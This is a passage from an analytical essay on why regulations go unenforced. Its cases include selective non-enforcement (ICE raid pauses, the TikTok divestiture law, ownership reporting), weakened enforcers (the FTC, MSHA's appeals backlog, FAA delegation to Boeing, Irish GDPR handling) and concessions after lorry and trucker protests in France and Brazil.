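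Congress can overcome the presumption by writing a statute that tells the agency when to act. In a 1975 case about a union election, the law required the Secretary of Labor to sue if he found probable cause of a violation, so a court could review his decision not to sue. The justices in *Chaney* also left open whether courts could review a general policy so extreme that it amounted to abdicating the agency's responsibilities. Justice Brennan added that the presumption would not protect a refusal to enforce the law in return for a bribe. Justice Marshall agreed that the prisoners should lose but rejected the presumption because he thought it contrary to the rule of law. He would have let courts review refusals to enforce, with deference to any agency that gave a sensible reason.

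Anyone who wants to use one of these exceptions also needs standing, which means an injury that courts recognise as grounds to sue. Texas and Louisiana challenged the 2021 immigration priorities, arguing that the policy left them paying to imprison, educate and treat people whom the federal government should have arrested. The trial court agreed that they would bear extra costs, but in *United States v. Texas* (2023), eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices concluded that the states could not sue. Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion relied on a 1973 ruling that nobody has a legally recognised interest in the prosecution of someone else. He allowed that the answer might differ if Congress created a right to sue, or if the executive had "wholly abandoned" its duty to make arrests or bring prosecutions. In *Supreme Court Limits States’ Ability to Challenge Immigration Enforcement Policies*,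 the Congressional Research Service expects the decision to affect states' challenges to federal enforcement policies outside immigration too.

A firm that an agency penalises can almost always challenge the penalty in court, because it is the object of the agency's action, but people the firm has harmed usually cannot go to court to demand a penalty. This gives agencies another reason to be lenient, much like the fear of complaints in Leaver's model.

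Dutch law gives the public much more power to contest inaction. Anyone with a direct interest can ask an authority to act against a violation, and the authority must issue a decision, which the applicant can contest and then appeal. A letter promising to look into the matter does not count as a decision, according to Law & More's *Request for enforcement*, and applicants can also appeal if the authority fails to decide. On 5 March 2025 the Raad van State, the Netherlands' highest general administrative court, reaffirmed that authorities have a duty in principle to enforce, according to its annual survey of rulings, the *Jurisprudentieoverzicht*. An authority may decline to enforce only if the circumstances of a case outweigh the public interest in enforcement, for example if there is a concrete prospect that the activity will become legal.

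A month later, the same court considered a province's refusal to act against a lily grower who was using pesticides near a protected nature area. The judges found that the province had not justified its view that there was no violation, and that it had no scientific basis for claiming that a distance of 250 metres would rule out any effects. But Dutch courts do not always insist on action. Melkvee's *Handhaving PAS-melders voorlopig van de baan* reports on three cases in which an environmental group wanted provinces to act against businesses without nature permits, including a dairy farm and a meat processor. The court listed five grounds that could justify restraint. A Dutch authority may therefore leave a rule unenforced, but it may have to defend its reasons before a judge.

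### Raids on farms and meatpacking plants

Since 1986, American law has prohibited employers from knowingly hiring people who lack permission to work, and presidents of both parties have enforced it unevenly. In May 1998, agents of the Immigration and Naturalization Service raided the Vidalia onion fields in Georgia during the harvest. They made few arrests, but thousands of workers stayed away from the fields. Both of Georgia's senators and three of its representatives complained to the administration that the agency did not understand farmers' needs. The agency then agreed with the growers to stop the raids until the harvest was over. This was selective non-enforcement, because the agency had shown it could act but chose to stop for the benefit of one group of employers. It was also a concession, because the agency stopped in response to the disruption of the harvest.

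The agency tried a less disruptive method in Nebraska. In Operation Vanguard, in 1998 and 1999, it compared the records of about 24,000 workers at some 40 meatpacking plants with government databases, and asked to interview more than 4,000 whose papers looked doubtful. About 1,000 came, and agents arrested 34 of them. Most of the others never appeared, although some had already changed jobs. The agency had planned to repeat the checks regularly, which would have made it hard for the plants to keep relying on unauthorised workers. Nebraska's governor and one of its senators objected, and the industry hired a former governor as a lobbyist. The agency did not continue the programme.

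Besides political pressure, another obstacle was the Social Security Administration's objection, on privacy grounds, to further use of its records. The longer decline in workplace enforcement also had more than one cause. Congressional auditors found that the government notified 417 employers in fiscal year 1999 that it intended to fine them, and only 3 in fiscal year 2004. After the September 2001 attacks, the government moved agents to airports, power plants and other sensitive sites, so some of that fall reflected a real change in priorities.

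The pause of June 2025 left much clearer evidence. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency now responsible for these raids, raided a meat plant in Omaha on 10 June. The next day, the Secretary of Agriculture reportedly told President Trump that farmers were worried about arrests and raids, according to a timeline by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank. On 12 June Trump promised changes on social media, and that evening a senior ICE official emailed regional offices. The official told them to "hold all work site enforcement investigations/operations" at farms, meatpacking plants, restaurants and hotels, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported*. Agents could still investigate human trafficking, money laundering and drug smuggling there, but were not to arrest people they came across who had no criminal record.

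The department's leaders reversed the pause after four days, in a 16 June call to 30 field offices. CBS News' *Trump officials lift short-lived pause on ICE arrests* reports that officers could resume targeted operations in these industries. Reuters reported that ICE officials also heard about a daily quota of 3,000 arrests, which would have been difficult to meet without arrests at workplaces. The White House official in charge of border policy then said that worksite operations would "massively expand", according to Miller Mayer's *President Trump Backtracks on Pause in ICE Enforcement* (2025). That September, agents arrested 475 people at the construction site of a Hyundai battery plant in Georgia.

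The June email fits the definition of selective non-enforcement used here. ICE could raid these businesses, an official told it in writing to stop, and employers in the named industries stood to gain, as did their workers. The Agriculture Secretary's conversation suggests that farmers' complaints were a cause. But the episode also shows that a revocable policy gives an industry little protection when the same government has promised other supporters something incompatible with it.

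### The TikTok divestiture law

Congress took unusual care to make its 2024 law on TikTok work without much enforcement. The law prohibited app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok in the United States while its Chinese owner, ByteDance, controlled it. A company that broke the law faced a penalty of $5,000 for each American user, and *The TikTok ban that wasn't* (Rozenshtein, 2025) puts the number of users at 170 million. The House passed the law by 360 votes to 58 and the Senate by 79 to 18. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld it on 17 January 2025 in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025).

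When the law took effect on 19 January, Apple and Google removed TikTok from their stores, and Oracle and Akamai stopped hosting it. Trump, who was to take office the next day, promised to protect the companies from liability, and Oracle and Akamai restored the service that evening, after about 12 hours. On 20 January he ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. Apple and Google returned the app to their stores on 13 February, after the Attorney General wrote to assure them that they would not face penalties, according to Engadget's *the letters that let Apple and Google ignore the TikTok ban*.

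Trump extended the pause in April, June and September. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, but the president first had to certify to Congress that a legally binding sale was under way. Rozenshtein points out that no such sale existed. The Justice Department justified the delay by citing the president's responsibility for national security and foreign policy. In a later letter, the department went beyond promising leniency and told Google that it had "committed no violation of the Act".

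The maximum penalty for a company that served all 170 million of TikTok's American users would have been $850 billion. Even a 1% chance of paying it would give an expected penalty of $8.5 billion, far more than most companies could earn from hosting one app. The companies presumably thought the real chance was much smaller, or worried more about angering the new president. They still had reason to worry about the penalty. *Trump's TikTok Executive Order and the Limits of Executive Non-Enforcement* (Rozenshtein, 2025) draws on work by legal scholar Zachary Price, who found that courts sometimes protect defendants whom officials had told that their conduct was lawful, but generally not those who had only a promise that nobody would prosecute them. The Attorney General's letters declared the conduct lawful, but a court might doubt that large companies with excellent lawyers could reasonably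 believe this, particularly after they had shut the service down to comply. The government has five years to bring a case, so it could still pursue violations from January 2025 after Trump's term ends in January 2029.

The companies gained a year of business, and ByteDance kept an app it would otherwise have had to sell or close. Trump also gained. Rozenshtein argues that the threat of enforcement gave the White House leverage over some of the country's largest firms on matters unrelated to TikTok. The case also fits Holland's account, because leniency towards a company was popular with the app's many users. The case is harder to call capture, because the hosting companies and app stores initially obeyed the law.

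In June 2025 Rozenshtein also warned that China had little incentive to approve a sale if it believed that Trump would never enforce the law. The owners eventually reached a deal, which closed on 22 January 2026, a day before the last pause was due to end, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX together own 45% of the new American company. ByteDance keeps 19.9%, just under the 20% at which the law treats a foreign stake as control. Trump had already issued an order declaring the arrangement a "qualified divestiture", according to a memo by the House Republican Policy Committee. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) reports that by July 2026 government lawyers had also concluded that a separate ban on TikTok on official devices no longer applied.

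Defenders can therefore say that the pause produced the sale Congress wanted. But it lasted just over a year, about four times as long as the extension Congress had allowed. The executive that had declined to enforce the law also decided whether the sale satisfied it. Executive Functions' *Corporate Responsibility and Non-Enforcement of the TikTok Ban*, a commentary on presidential power, found hardly any serious argument that the non-enforcement was lawful. The orders look much like the abdication the justices mentioned in *Chaney*, but anyone challenging them on that ground would still have needed standing.

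### Reporting who owns a company

The US Treasury at first treated the Corporate Transparency Act similarly, but then took a different course. Under this 2021 law, most companies had to tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) who owned and controlled them. Supporters said this would help investigators uncover money laundering and other abuses of shell companies, according to Leddy's *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule*. FinCEN had expected about 32 million companies to report.

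On 2 March 2025 the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the reporting requirement against American citizens or American companies. Later that month FinCEN issued an interim rule exempting them, so that only foreign companies registered in the United States still had to report, according to the legal briefing *March Update Corporate Transparency Act (CTA)*. Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz report in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* that a final rule making the exemption permanent took effect on 14 August 2026.

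Only the few weeks before the interim rule count as selective non-enforcement. American companies still had a legal duty to report then, but the Treasury announced that it would not use its power to fine those that failed to. Once the exemption was in force, a company that filed nothing was no longer breaking the rule. Congress had allowed the Treasury to exempt further types of company under certain conditions, so the remaining legal question is whether the Treasury could use that power to exempt almost every company the law covered. *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act*, a briefing by the law firm Butler Snow, cautions that the matter may not be settled for domestic companies.

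The decision spared small businesses paperwork and helped anyone who wanted to hide behind an American shell company, but this does not show that either group brought it about. The Treasury will also delete the reports that Americans have already filed, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). A future government could restore the duty to report, but it would have to collect the information again.

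### Marijuana as a hard case

Federal restraint towards marijuana is harder to classify. When voters in Colorado and Washington legalised recreational sales in 2012, growing and selling the drug remained federal crimes. In August 2013 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to concentrate on eight concerns, including sales to children, profits for criminal gangs and shipments to states where the drug was illegal. In states that regulated the trade strictly, prosecutors were generally to leave other cases to state authorities.

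The federal policy towards licensed marijuana shops was selective non-enforcement, even though the Justice Department described it as a matter of priorities. The government did not have enough agents to pursue every marijuana user, but it could have closed the licensed shops without much trouble. They had public addresses and state permits, and prosecutors could have threatened to seize the buildings from their landlords. The department would probably have left the shops alone even if its budget had doubled.

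From December 2014, Congress barred the Justice Department from spending money to prevent states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws. Federal courts applied this ban to prosecutions of people who fully complied with those laws, so prosecutors no longer had discretion in such cases. Recreational sellers had no such protection. In January 2018, Attorney General Jeff Sessions withdrew the 2013 policy and left the decision to individual federal prosecutors. Most continued to leave licensed sellers alone, but the sellers had learned that a single memorandum could remove their main assurance.

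Licensed sellers gained a great deal from the policy, but the recreational industry barely existed when it began, so industry lobbying is unlikely to explain it. State voters are a better explanation. A policy can therefore meet the definition of selective non-enforcement without any sign of capture, and meeting the definition does not settle whether the policy was wrong.

### Can selective non-enforcement be legitimate?

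Defenders of selective non-enforcement argue that there are good reasons for restraint besides scarce resources. In the Texas case, Kavanaugh wrote that the executive must also respond to changing public needs, and that courts lack meaningful standards for judging how it does so. Legislatures are slow to revise old laws, and strict enforcement in the meantime can do more harm than the violations. Holland adds that leniency can be open and even-handed. When President Obama suspended the deportation of many young immigrants in 2012, he exempted the whole group rather than rewarding his own supporters. A government can reverse such a policy if it turns out badly, and voters can punish a president who ignores a law they value.

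Critics reply that selective non-enforcement can have much the same effect as repeal without the votes and reasons that repeal requires. Repealing a statute normally takes a majority vote in each chamber of Congress and the president's signature, and an agency that revokes a regulation has to give reasons that a court can review. One president's signature was enough to stop enforcement of the TikTok law, which 360 representatives and 79 senators had voted for. According to Price, courts seldom hold the government to promises of non-enforcement because doing so would give presidents a power to suspend laws. Howe (2023) reports in *Texas and Louisiana lack right to challenge Biden immigration policy, court rules* that Justice Alito, the only dissenter in the Texas case, made a related comparison with the English kings who claimed such a power before the revolution that deposed James II.

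Elections are a weak answer to this objection when voters cannot see the policy. The government never published the ICE email of June 2025, for example. The ease of reversing non-enforcement can also be a drawback, because a firm that depends on an official's restraint has a reason to keep that official happy. Repeal removes that dependence, since the law no longer applies unless lawmakers pass it again.

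The critics' case is strongest when the government has the resources to enforce the law, exempts a particular company and leaves nobody able to challenge the decision. The TikTok orders had all these features. The Treasury's decision on company ownership may have weakened its law more permanently, but it produced a published rule with stated reasons, which opponents can contest. Marshall's proposal in *Chaney* would have let courts review both decisions if somebody had standing to sue, while an agency that was only short of staff could have defended itself easily. Dutch courts already work roughly this way.

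## Weakening the enforcer: staff, money, information and procedure

A weakened enforcer needs a different remedy from one that practises selective non-enforcement, because replacing a reluctant official does not reduce a backlog of 16,000 cases. Firms are not always to blame for the weakness. Legislatures sometimes underfund agencies for their own reasons, agencies write their own bad procedures, and a firm that benefits may only have used its legal rights.

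### Cutting an agency's budget and powers

In 1978 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, proposed strict limits on television advertising to children. Westen (2006), who ran the proceeding, describes the plan in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children*. The FTC wanted to ban all television advertising to children too young to understand that a commercial is trying to sell them something, and, for older children of roughly eight to eleven, advertisements for highly sugared products that could damage their teeth.

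The proposal united broadcasters, advertisers, and food and toy companies against the agency. They argued that a ban would violate freedom of speech. Trade associations and companies sued over the proceeding, and the federal judge Gesell addressed their suit in a 1978 memorandum. Pertschuk (1981), who chaired the FTC at the time, recalled that the opponents got unexpected help from a Washington Post editorial ridiculing the plan, which showed members of Congress that they could stop it at little political risk. An advertising lobbyist told him with delight that the attack had come "not from our guys but from their guy".

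The industries then targeted the agency's funding. Congress had to reauthorise the FTC every three years, and Riegel (1981), in *The FTC in the 1980's*, calls the authorisation bill the agency's "Achilles' heel". Cereal makers and broadcasters had many allies, because the FTC was also looking into funeral homes, insurance and the bodies that set product standards. A dispute over whether Congress should be able to veto the agency's rules had held up its funding in 1977 and 1978. In the spring of 1980 its funding ran out and the FTC briefly closed.

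Congress restored the funding that May in the *Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980*, but reduced the agency's authority over each of those industries. It barred the FTC from using unfairness as the basis for any rule on children's advertising in the pending proceeding or a similar one. The agency could still have argued that the advertising was deceptive, but it ended the proceeding in 1981 without a rule, after hearings that produced 66,000 pages of testimony, according to CatholicPhilly's *A long history of advertising to kids and of trying to stymie it* (2017).

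Industry did much to cause this weakness. The companies targeted the FTC's funding, lobbied Congress, and got the restriction they wanted. This comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture, which requires intent and effective action, but Congress gave way while the FTC's own officials wanted the rule. The newspaper and the supporters of a congressional veto also contributed, since they opposed the agency for their own reasons.

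Defenders of the 1980 law say that an elected Congress restrained an agency that had overreached. The law firm Collier Shannon Scott takes this view in a history of the FTC, arguing that the agency's old definition of unfairness had failed to keep it within its legal limits. That is a reasonable objection to the children's rule, which would have banned a great deal of truthful advertising, but a poor reason to let funding lapse for the whole agency, including its work against ordinary fraud.

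### Coal operators and the appeals backlog

The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) inspects every underground mine in the United States four times a year. In 1977 Congress also gave it the power to issue a notice to mines with a "pattern of violations". After that notice, MSHA must order miners out of the affected area whenever it finds another serious violation, and they stay out until the operator has fixed it. An operator can lose far more from halted production than from a fine. Yet the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations* (2010) found that the agency had issued only one such notice, in 2008, and had not enforced it.

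Much of the fault was MSHA's. It took nearly 13 years to write the necessary regulation, and then added two restrictions that the law did not require. It would count a violation only after any appeal had ended, and it would warn an operator and give it time to improve before imposing the sanction. Mining companies supported the first restriction and unions opposed it. Some commenters predicted that operators would challenge every serious citation to delay a finding. MSHA replied that such a severe sanction required clear notice.

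The prediction came true after 2006, when three mine disasters killed 19 people. Congress and MSHA raised penalties, MSHA hired more inspectors, and in 2007 it began to screen mines systematically for patterns of violations. Operators responded by filing far more appeals, as the agency's head told a House committee (Main 2010, *Statement of Joseph A. Main*).

| | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Violations cited | 128,000 | 175,000 |
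| Penalties proposed | $24.9 million | $141.2 million |
| Share of violations contested | 6% | 27% |
| Share of penalty money contested | 29% | 66% |
| Citations newly contested | 7,200 | 46,526 |
| Contested citations resolved | 7,182 | 20,393 |

By February 2010, about 82,000 violations and $210 million in penalties were pending before the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent tribunal with ten trial judges. Contested cases that ended in 2009 had taken an average of 587 days, up from 374 in 2006. Ten corporations and the companies they controlled accounted for 39% of the backlog.

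An operator could gain even from an appeal it was sure to lose, because a violation did not count towards a pattern of violations while it was under appeal. MSHA and the tribunal threw out only about 0.5% of citations entirely. Most disputes were about how dangerous the violation was or how negligent the operator had been.

Main told the Senate that Massey Energy contested 77% of the serious citations at its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia between 2007 and 2009. In 2009 alone, MSHA issued 515 citations and orders there. Of these, 48 were orders to withdraw miners because of repeated serious violations that the operator knew or should have known about. The mine received such orders at nearly 19 times the national rate. An explosion there killed 29 miners on 5 April 2010.

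The mine had also escaped the sanction for reasons other than its appeals. The House Education and Labor Committee's *Chair Miller Releases List of Dangerous Mines Escaping Tighter Scrutiny* lists Upper Big Branch among 48 mines that avoided a warning in October 2009 because of unresolved appeals. But MSHA also found that a computer error had wrongly left the mine off its list. Even a warning would probably have changed little, because operators could avoid the sanction by cutting serious violations by 30% within 90 days. Upper Big Branch cut its serious violations by nearly 65% in the last three months of 2009, and it had escaped the sanction the same way after a warning in 2007. The warning stage therefore protected this mine at least as much as the appeals did.

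MSHA also made poor use of its ordinary powers. The Independent Assessment Panel's *An Independent Panel Assessment of An Internal Review of MSHA Enforcement Actions* (2012) accepted that Massey had caused the explosion and concealed violations, but noted that the company could not have hidden the coal dust throughout the mine or the missing roof supports. The panel concluded that timely enforcement would have made the explosion less likely and might have prevented it. MSHA's internal review linked the agency's failings to budget cuts, inexperienced inspectors and management turnover (Safety+Health, *MSHA review describes enforcement mistakes at UBB*). WFAE (2012) reports that staff shortages also led the agency to skip special investigations into whether Massey officials had knowingly broken the rules.

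The industry defended the appeals as due process. In *Testimony of Bruce Watzman*, Watzman (2010) told the House committee, on behalf of the National Mining Association, that the appeals endangered nobody because operators must fix hazards by the inspector's deadline whether or not they appeal. He blamed the backlog on MSHA, which had raised penalties while ending the informal meetings where operators used to settle disputes. Main agreed that operators still had to make repairs, and planned to bring the early meetings back, but he argued that the delays had severely weakened the penalties as a deterrent. An operator that faces little penalty beyond repairing the hazards inspectors find has little reason to prevent new ones.

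The timing does not show who was right about the cause. Operators contested 15% of violations in 2007, up from 7% in 2006. MSHA did not formally end most of the meetings until February 2008, but Watzman says the agency had already stopped scheduling them for most of 2007. Both sides probably contributed. Operators, especially a few large ones, filled the tribunal with appeals, but MSHA's regulation had made those appeals valuable.

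Enforcement improved after the explosion. In July 2010 Congress provided $22 million, mainly to reduce the backlog, according to the U.S. Department of Labor and Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission's *Case Backlog Reduction Project Joint Operating Plan* (2010). The U.S. Department of Labor's *Mine Safety's Main reviews five years of progress* reports that the number of contested citations awaiting a decision fell from about 89,000 at the end of 2010 to 27,500 four years later. MSHA placed two mines in pattern status in 2011, and the total had reached seven by October 2014. A 2013 regulation abolished the warning stage and allowed the agency to count violations still under appeal.

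The U.S. Department of Labor's *MSHA chief* credits these reforms with a 62% fall in serious violations at the mines that had received warnings or sanctions. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, because MSHA selected the mines when their records were at their worst. MSHA imposed the first two sanctions before the new regulation existed, under the same law and with the warning stage still in place, so a determined agency could have used the power earlier. The Inspector General had likewise blamed a lack of leadership and priority under successive administrations.

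### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve a new aircraft design before an airline can fly it, but Congress requires the agency to delegate some of this work to manufacturers. At Boeing, employees known as authorised representatives check designs against FAA requirements on the agency's behalf. This is risky if inspectors tend to please whoever pays them, as an experiment with environmental auditors in India suggests they do.

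Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 189 people in October 2018 and 157 in March 2019, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). In both crashes a failed sensor set off MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down. The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed the crashes on Boeing's technical assumptions, its lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee's majority staff wrote the report, so it reflects one party's reading of the evidence.

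Boeing gave the FAA a huge amount of data, much as in information capture, but left unclear the most important point, which was whether MCAS was a new system. The committee's chairman told reporters that the company never presented it as one, and that staff at an internal meeting in 2013 had agreed not to discuss it outside Boeing. A new system might have required pilots to train in simulators, which CBS News reports could have cost Boeing up to $400 million under its contract with Southwest Airlines alone.

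Some of the authorised representatives did not tell the FAA what it was missing, although they could have. According to Business Jet Traveler, one raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 that never reached the agency. Boeing also withheld evidence about how slowly a pilot might react to MCAS, although no rule obliged it to disclose this. A Senate Commerce Committee report on whistleblowers describes a similar conflict at the engine maker GE, where an employee named Kucera had to prepare engines to pass tests and also run those tests for the FAA.

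FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). Those experts understood the problems, so this finding points towards capture rather than a lack of information. The FAA's failure to recognise the importance of MCAS is a clearer case of a weakened enforcer. Boeing caused it by concealing what the software did, although Congress had created the system that made the FAA so dependent on the company.

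The main defence of delegation is that the FAA could not afford to replace it. In March 2019 the agency's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Manufacturers' engineers also tend to know their own designs best. Good Morning America reported that Elwell's successor told a House committee the system was not broken, but accepted that it could improve.

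These are good reasons for the FAA to rely on Boeing's engineers, but the FAA could do so without having those engineers answer to Boeing's managers or letting the company withhold test results. Even so, tighter enforcement might not have been enough. The committee's chairman described the aircraft as "compliant and not safe", which means the requirements themselves were partly at fault.

### One country's regulator for most of the technology industry

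The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. When a case affects people in several member states, the data protection authority in the country where the company has its main European base takes the lead. Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all have theirs in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads most of the largest technology cases. The other national authorities can object to its draft decisions. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, settles the dispute.

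This system has been slow. The privacy group noyb filed complaints about Facebook and Instagram on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect. The Irish commission announced its decisions in January 2023, more than four and a half years later, and imposed fines totalling €390 million. McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* attributes such delays to differences between national procedures. Companies can also delay payment, because the Irish commission cannot collect a fine until a court has confirmed it or any appeal has failed.

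Procedure and workload cannot explain the disagreements over what the decisions should say. In the Facebook and Instagram cases, the Irish commission accepted Meta's main legal argument until the board overruled the commission. The commission proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million, but imposed €225 million in 2021 after the board intervened. In 2023 it fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States, because the board insisted on a fine. The Irish commission was evidently more lenient than its counterparts as well as slower, though the reason is not clear from these cases.

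There is little sign that technology companies designed the bottleneck. Many had chosen Ireland before the GDPR existed, partly for its taxes, and legislators wanted to spare businesses from answering to every national authority separately. The companies still benefited. Ireland also depends on them for jobs and tax revenue, which gives them structural power over their regulator's home country, whether or not they use it.

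The Irish commission's defenders can say that these were the first large cases under a new law, against companies certain to appeal, and that a rushed decision might not have survived in court. A single lead authority also protects companies from contradictory orders. Neither argument explains why the EU left the procedures so different for so long. The EU later gave the European Commission its own enforcement powers in the Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act, which The Regulatory Review takes as an admission that the national data protection authorities were too weak.

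The EU reformed the procedure in November 2025, according to Pingen's *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints* (2026). Authorities will have to finish cross-border investigations within 15 months, with up to 12 more for complex cases, and will all apply the same tests for admitting complaints. Eubelius' *New European GDPR procedural rules for cross-border cases on the way* adds that companies under investigation will have a right to see and respond to provisional findings. The reform leaves the lead authority in place and covers only cases that begin after 2 April 2027, as Matheson's *New era for cross border GDPR enforcement* notes. The first 15-month deadlines will therefore not expire until the summer of 2028.

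### How to recognise a weakened enforcer

Outsiders can look for four signs of weakness, though each can mislead. The simplest is the number of staff per regulated firm. This number is of little use unless the staff have the experience to do the work, and in early 2010 about 55% of MSHA's coal inspectors had joined since July 2006. It also leaves out the judges who decide contested cases. Hiring mine inspectors without hiring judges made the backlog of cases worse. *Reducing the Growing Backlog of Contested Mine Safety Cases* (Jordan, 2010) reports that each judge at the mine safety tribunal had an average of 176 cases from 2004 to 2008 and 746 by early 2010.

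A long time to decision is another sign, but an average based only on closed cases can understate the delay because the hardest cases are still open. The age of open cases and the ratio of closed cases to new ones are safer measures. In 2009, the mine safety system resolved fewer than half as many contested citations as it received.

The share of the penalty amount first proposed that an agency finally collects shows how much survives appeals, settlements and bankruptcy. It should be measured after allowing enough time for appeals. A low share may mean that the original penalties were excessive, and an agency may have a high share only because it fines firms that won't fight back.

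The last sign is whether the agency ever uses its strongest power. Disuse can mean success if, as the enforcement pyramid assumes, the threat alone is enough. What happened to the firms that qualified for the sanction can show whether it was. Between 2007 and 2009, MSHA's screening identified 89 mines with a potential pattern of violations. Managers removed ten coal mines because they thought the agency lacked the resources to monitor them, and another eleven mines for other reasons. The remaining 68 received warnings, which often worked, at least for a while. District managers recommended the full sanction for nine mines that had not improved enough, but none ended up under it. In three of those cases, the agency downgraded the citations after the department's lawyers reviewed them in anticipation of a challenge.

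## Concessions after strikes, blockades and threats to withdraw

An agency with enough inspectors and clear legal powers can still have a rule dropped within days if the government gives in to disruption or threats. Ministers who make such a concession need not be captured by the industry, and may still believe in the rule when they drop it.

### Why governments give way quickly

A blockade empties shops and petrol stations within days, while the benefits of a rule tend to arrive over years and reach people who hardly notice them. In Stigler's account, voters ignored the oil quota because it cost each of them so little. The same voters notice a blockade and know the government could end it, but many of them mainly want it to stop, and the quickest way to stop it is to give the protesters what they ask for.

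A simple inequality illustrates the choice, though nobody has tested it as a model. A government yields when

*d* × *L* > *V* + *N*

where *d* is the daily cost of the disruption, *L* is the number of further days the government expects it to last, *V* is the value of the rule and *N* is the cost of inviting the next strike.

Suppose hauliers block a country's ports over a limit on driving hours. The blockade costs $40 million a day and ministers expect it to last another 20 days, so holding out would cost $800 million. They think the rule would prevent crashes costing $500 million, and that giving in would encourage future blockades costing $200 million. Giving in would therefore cost $700 million, which is less than holding out, so they yield. If the railways could carry enough freight to cut the daily cost to $30 million, holding out would cost $600 million and the government would keep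 the rule.

The decision depends on how ministers see these amounts. A minister who faces an election in three months may give little weight to crashes prevented in ten years' time, and may expect a successor to deal with the next strike. Governments are therefore likely to yield more often than the public interest justifies. Protesters can also raise *L* by looking determined, although they lose income while their lorries block the road.

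### The French lorry tax

In 2009 the French parliament voted almost unanimously for a tax on lorries, the *écotaxe*, which would charge an average of €0.13 per kilometre on about 15,000 kilometres of road. Lorries did not pay for the damage they caused, and foreign ones, which carried nearly 40% of road freight by 2015, did not pay the existing French lorry tax. *L’écotaxe poids lourds* (2017), a report by France's public auditors, the Cour des comptes, describes how the government tried to buy off opposition in advance. The government reduced the existing tax for French hauliers and gave Brittany a discount on the new one, which reached 50% in 2013.

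The discounts did not work. Brittany's food industry was in crisis, and protesters turned on the gantries that the state had put up over the roads to check that lorries were paying. Events then moved quickly:

- **26 October 2013:** Protesters wearing red caps (*bonnets rouges*), a reference to a Breton tax revolt of 1675, clashed with police at a gantry in Pont-de-Buis.
- **29 October:** Prime Minister Jean-Marc Ayrault suspended the tax, nine weeks before it was due to start.
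- **2 November:** Thousands of people demonstrated in Quimper anyway.
- **June 2014:** The government proposed a smaller toll, covering 4,000 kilometres of road.
- **9 October 2014:** The ecology minister suspended the smaller toll indefinitely after meeting the hauliers' organisations.
- **30 October 2014:** The state cancelled its contract with Écomouv', the company that was to collect the tax.

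The lorry tax had not yet cost Breton firms anything, so suspending it could do little for an industry already in trouble. The auditors found that nobody had analysed the consequences beforehand. The contract with Écomouv' did not provide for a suspension, and the state paid about €958 million in compensation. The chairman of a parliamentary inquiry said in the Assemblée nationale's *Mission d'information sur l'écotaxe poids lourds* (2014) that the government had put itself in a dead end.

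The auditors also put the lost revenue at €9.83 billion over the eleven years of the contract, but the government raised the tax on diesel instead. By the auditors' own estimate, this would leave the public finances about €1.5 billion better off between 2015 and 2024, even after the compensation. A deputy pointed out in a written question to the Assemblée nationale that foreign lorries would have borne 31% of the lorry tax but contributed only 2% of the extra diesel revenue. Much of the rest came from motorists, who had not taken part in the blockades. In late 2018 a further planned rise in fuel tax set off the "yellow vest" protests, and the government cancelled that increase as well. Its earlier retreat on the lorry tax may have encouraged these protests, but the grievances were different enough that nobody can be sure.

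### The Brazilian truckers' strike

Brazil's government had more reason to panic, because 85% of the country's goods travel by road, according to the Latin America Bureau's *Brazil lorry drivers’ strike brings chaos*. Petrobras, the state-controlled oil company, had begun setting fuel prices by the market in 2016, and by May 2018 truckers had been complaining about rising diesel prices for months.

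| Date in 2018 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 May | Truckers begin to block highways |
| 22 May | The government promises to reduce a tax on diesel |
| 24 May | Transport associations agree to suspend the strike for 15 days in return for cheaper diesel, but many drivers refuse |
| 25 May | President Michel Temer orders the security forces to clear the roads |
| 27 May | Temer offers a 60-day price cut of R$0.46 a litre, minimum freight rates and other benefits |
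| 31 May | The government announces the full cost, as the strike ends |

The police counted more than 2,000 blockades, according to Congresso em Foco's *Queda de Parente, desabastecimento, inquéritos* (2018). The deal of 24 May failed because the leaders who signed it did not represent all the drivers, most of whom were self-employed. *Brazilian Taxpayers Will Suffer the Consequences of Cheaper Diesel for Truckers*, a news report on that first deal, put its cost at about R$5 billion. Three days later a minister estimated that the new cut in the diesel price would cost R$10 billion, as Brasil de Fato reported. The final cost was R$13.5 billion, although this figure also included lost tax revenue.

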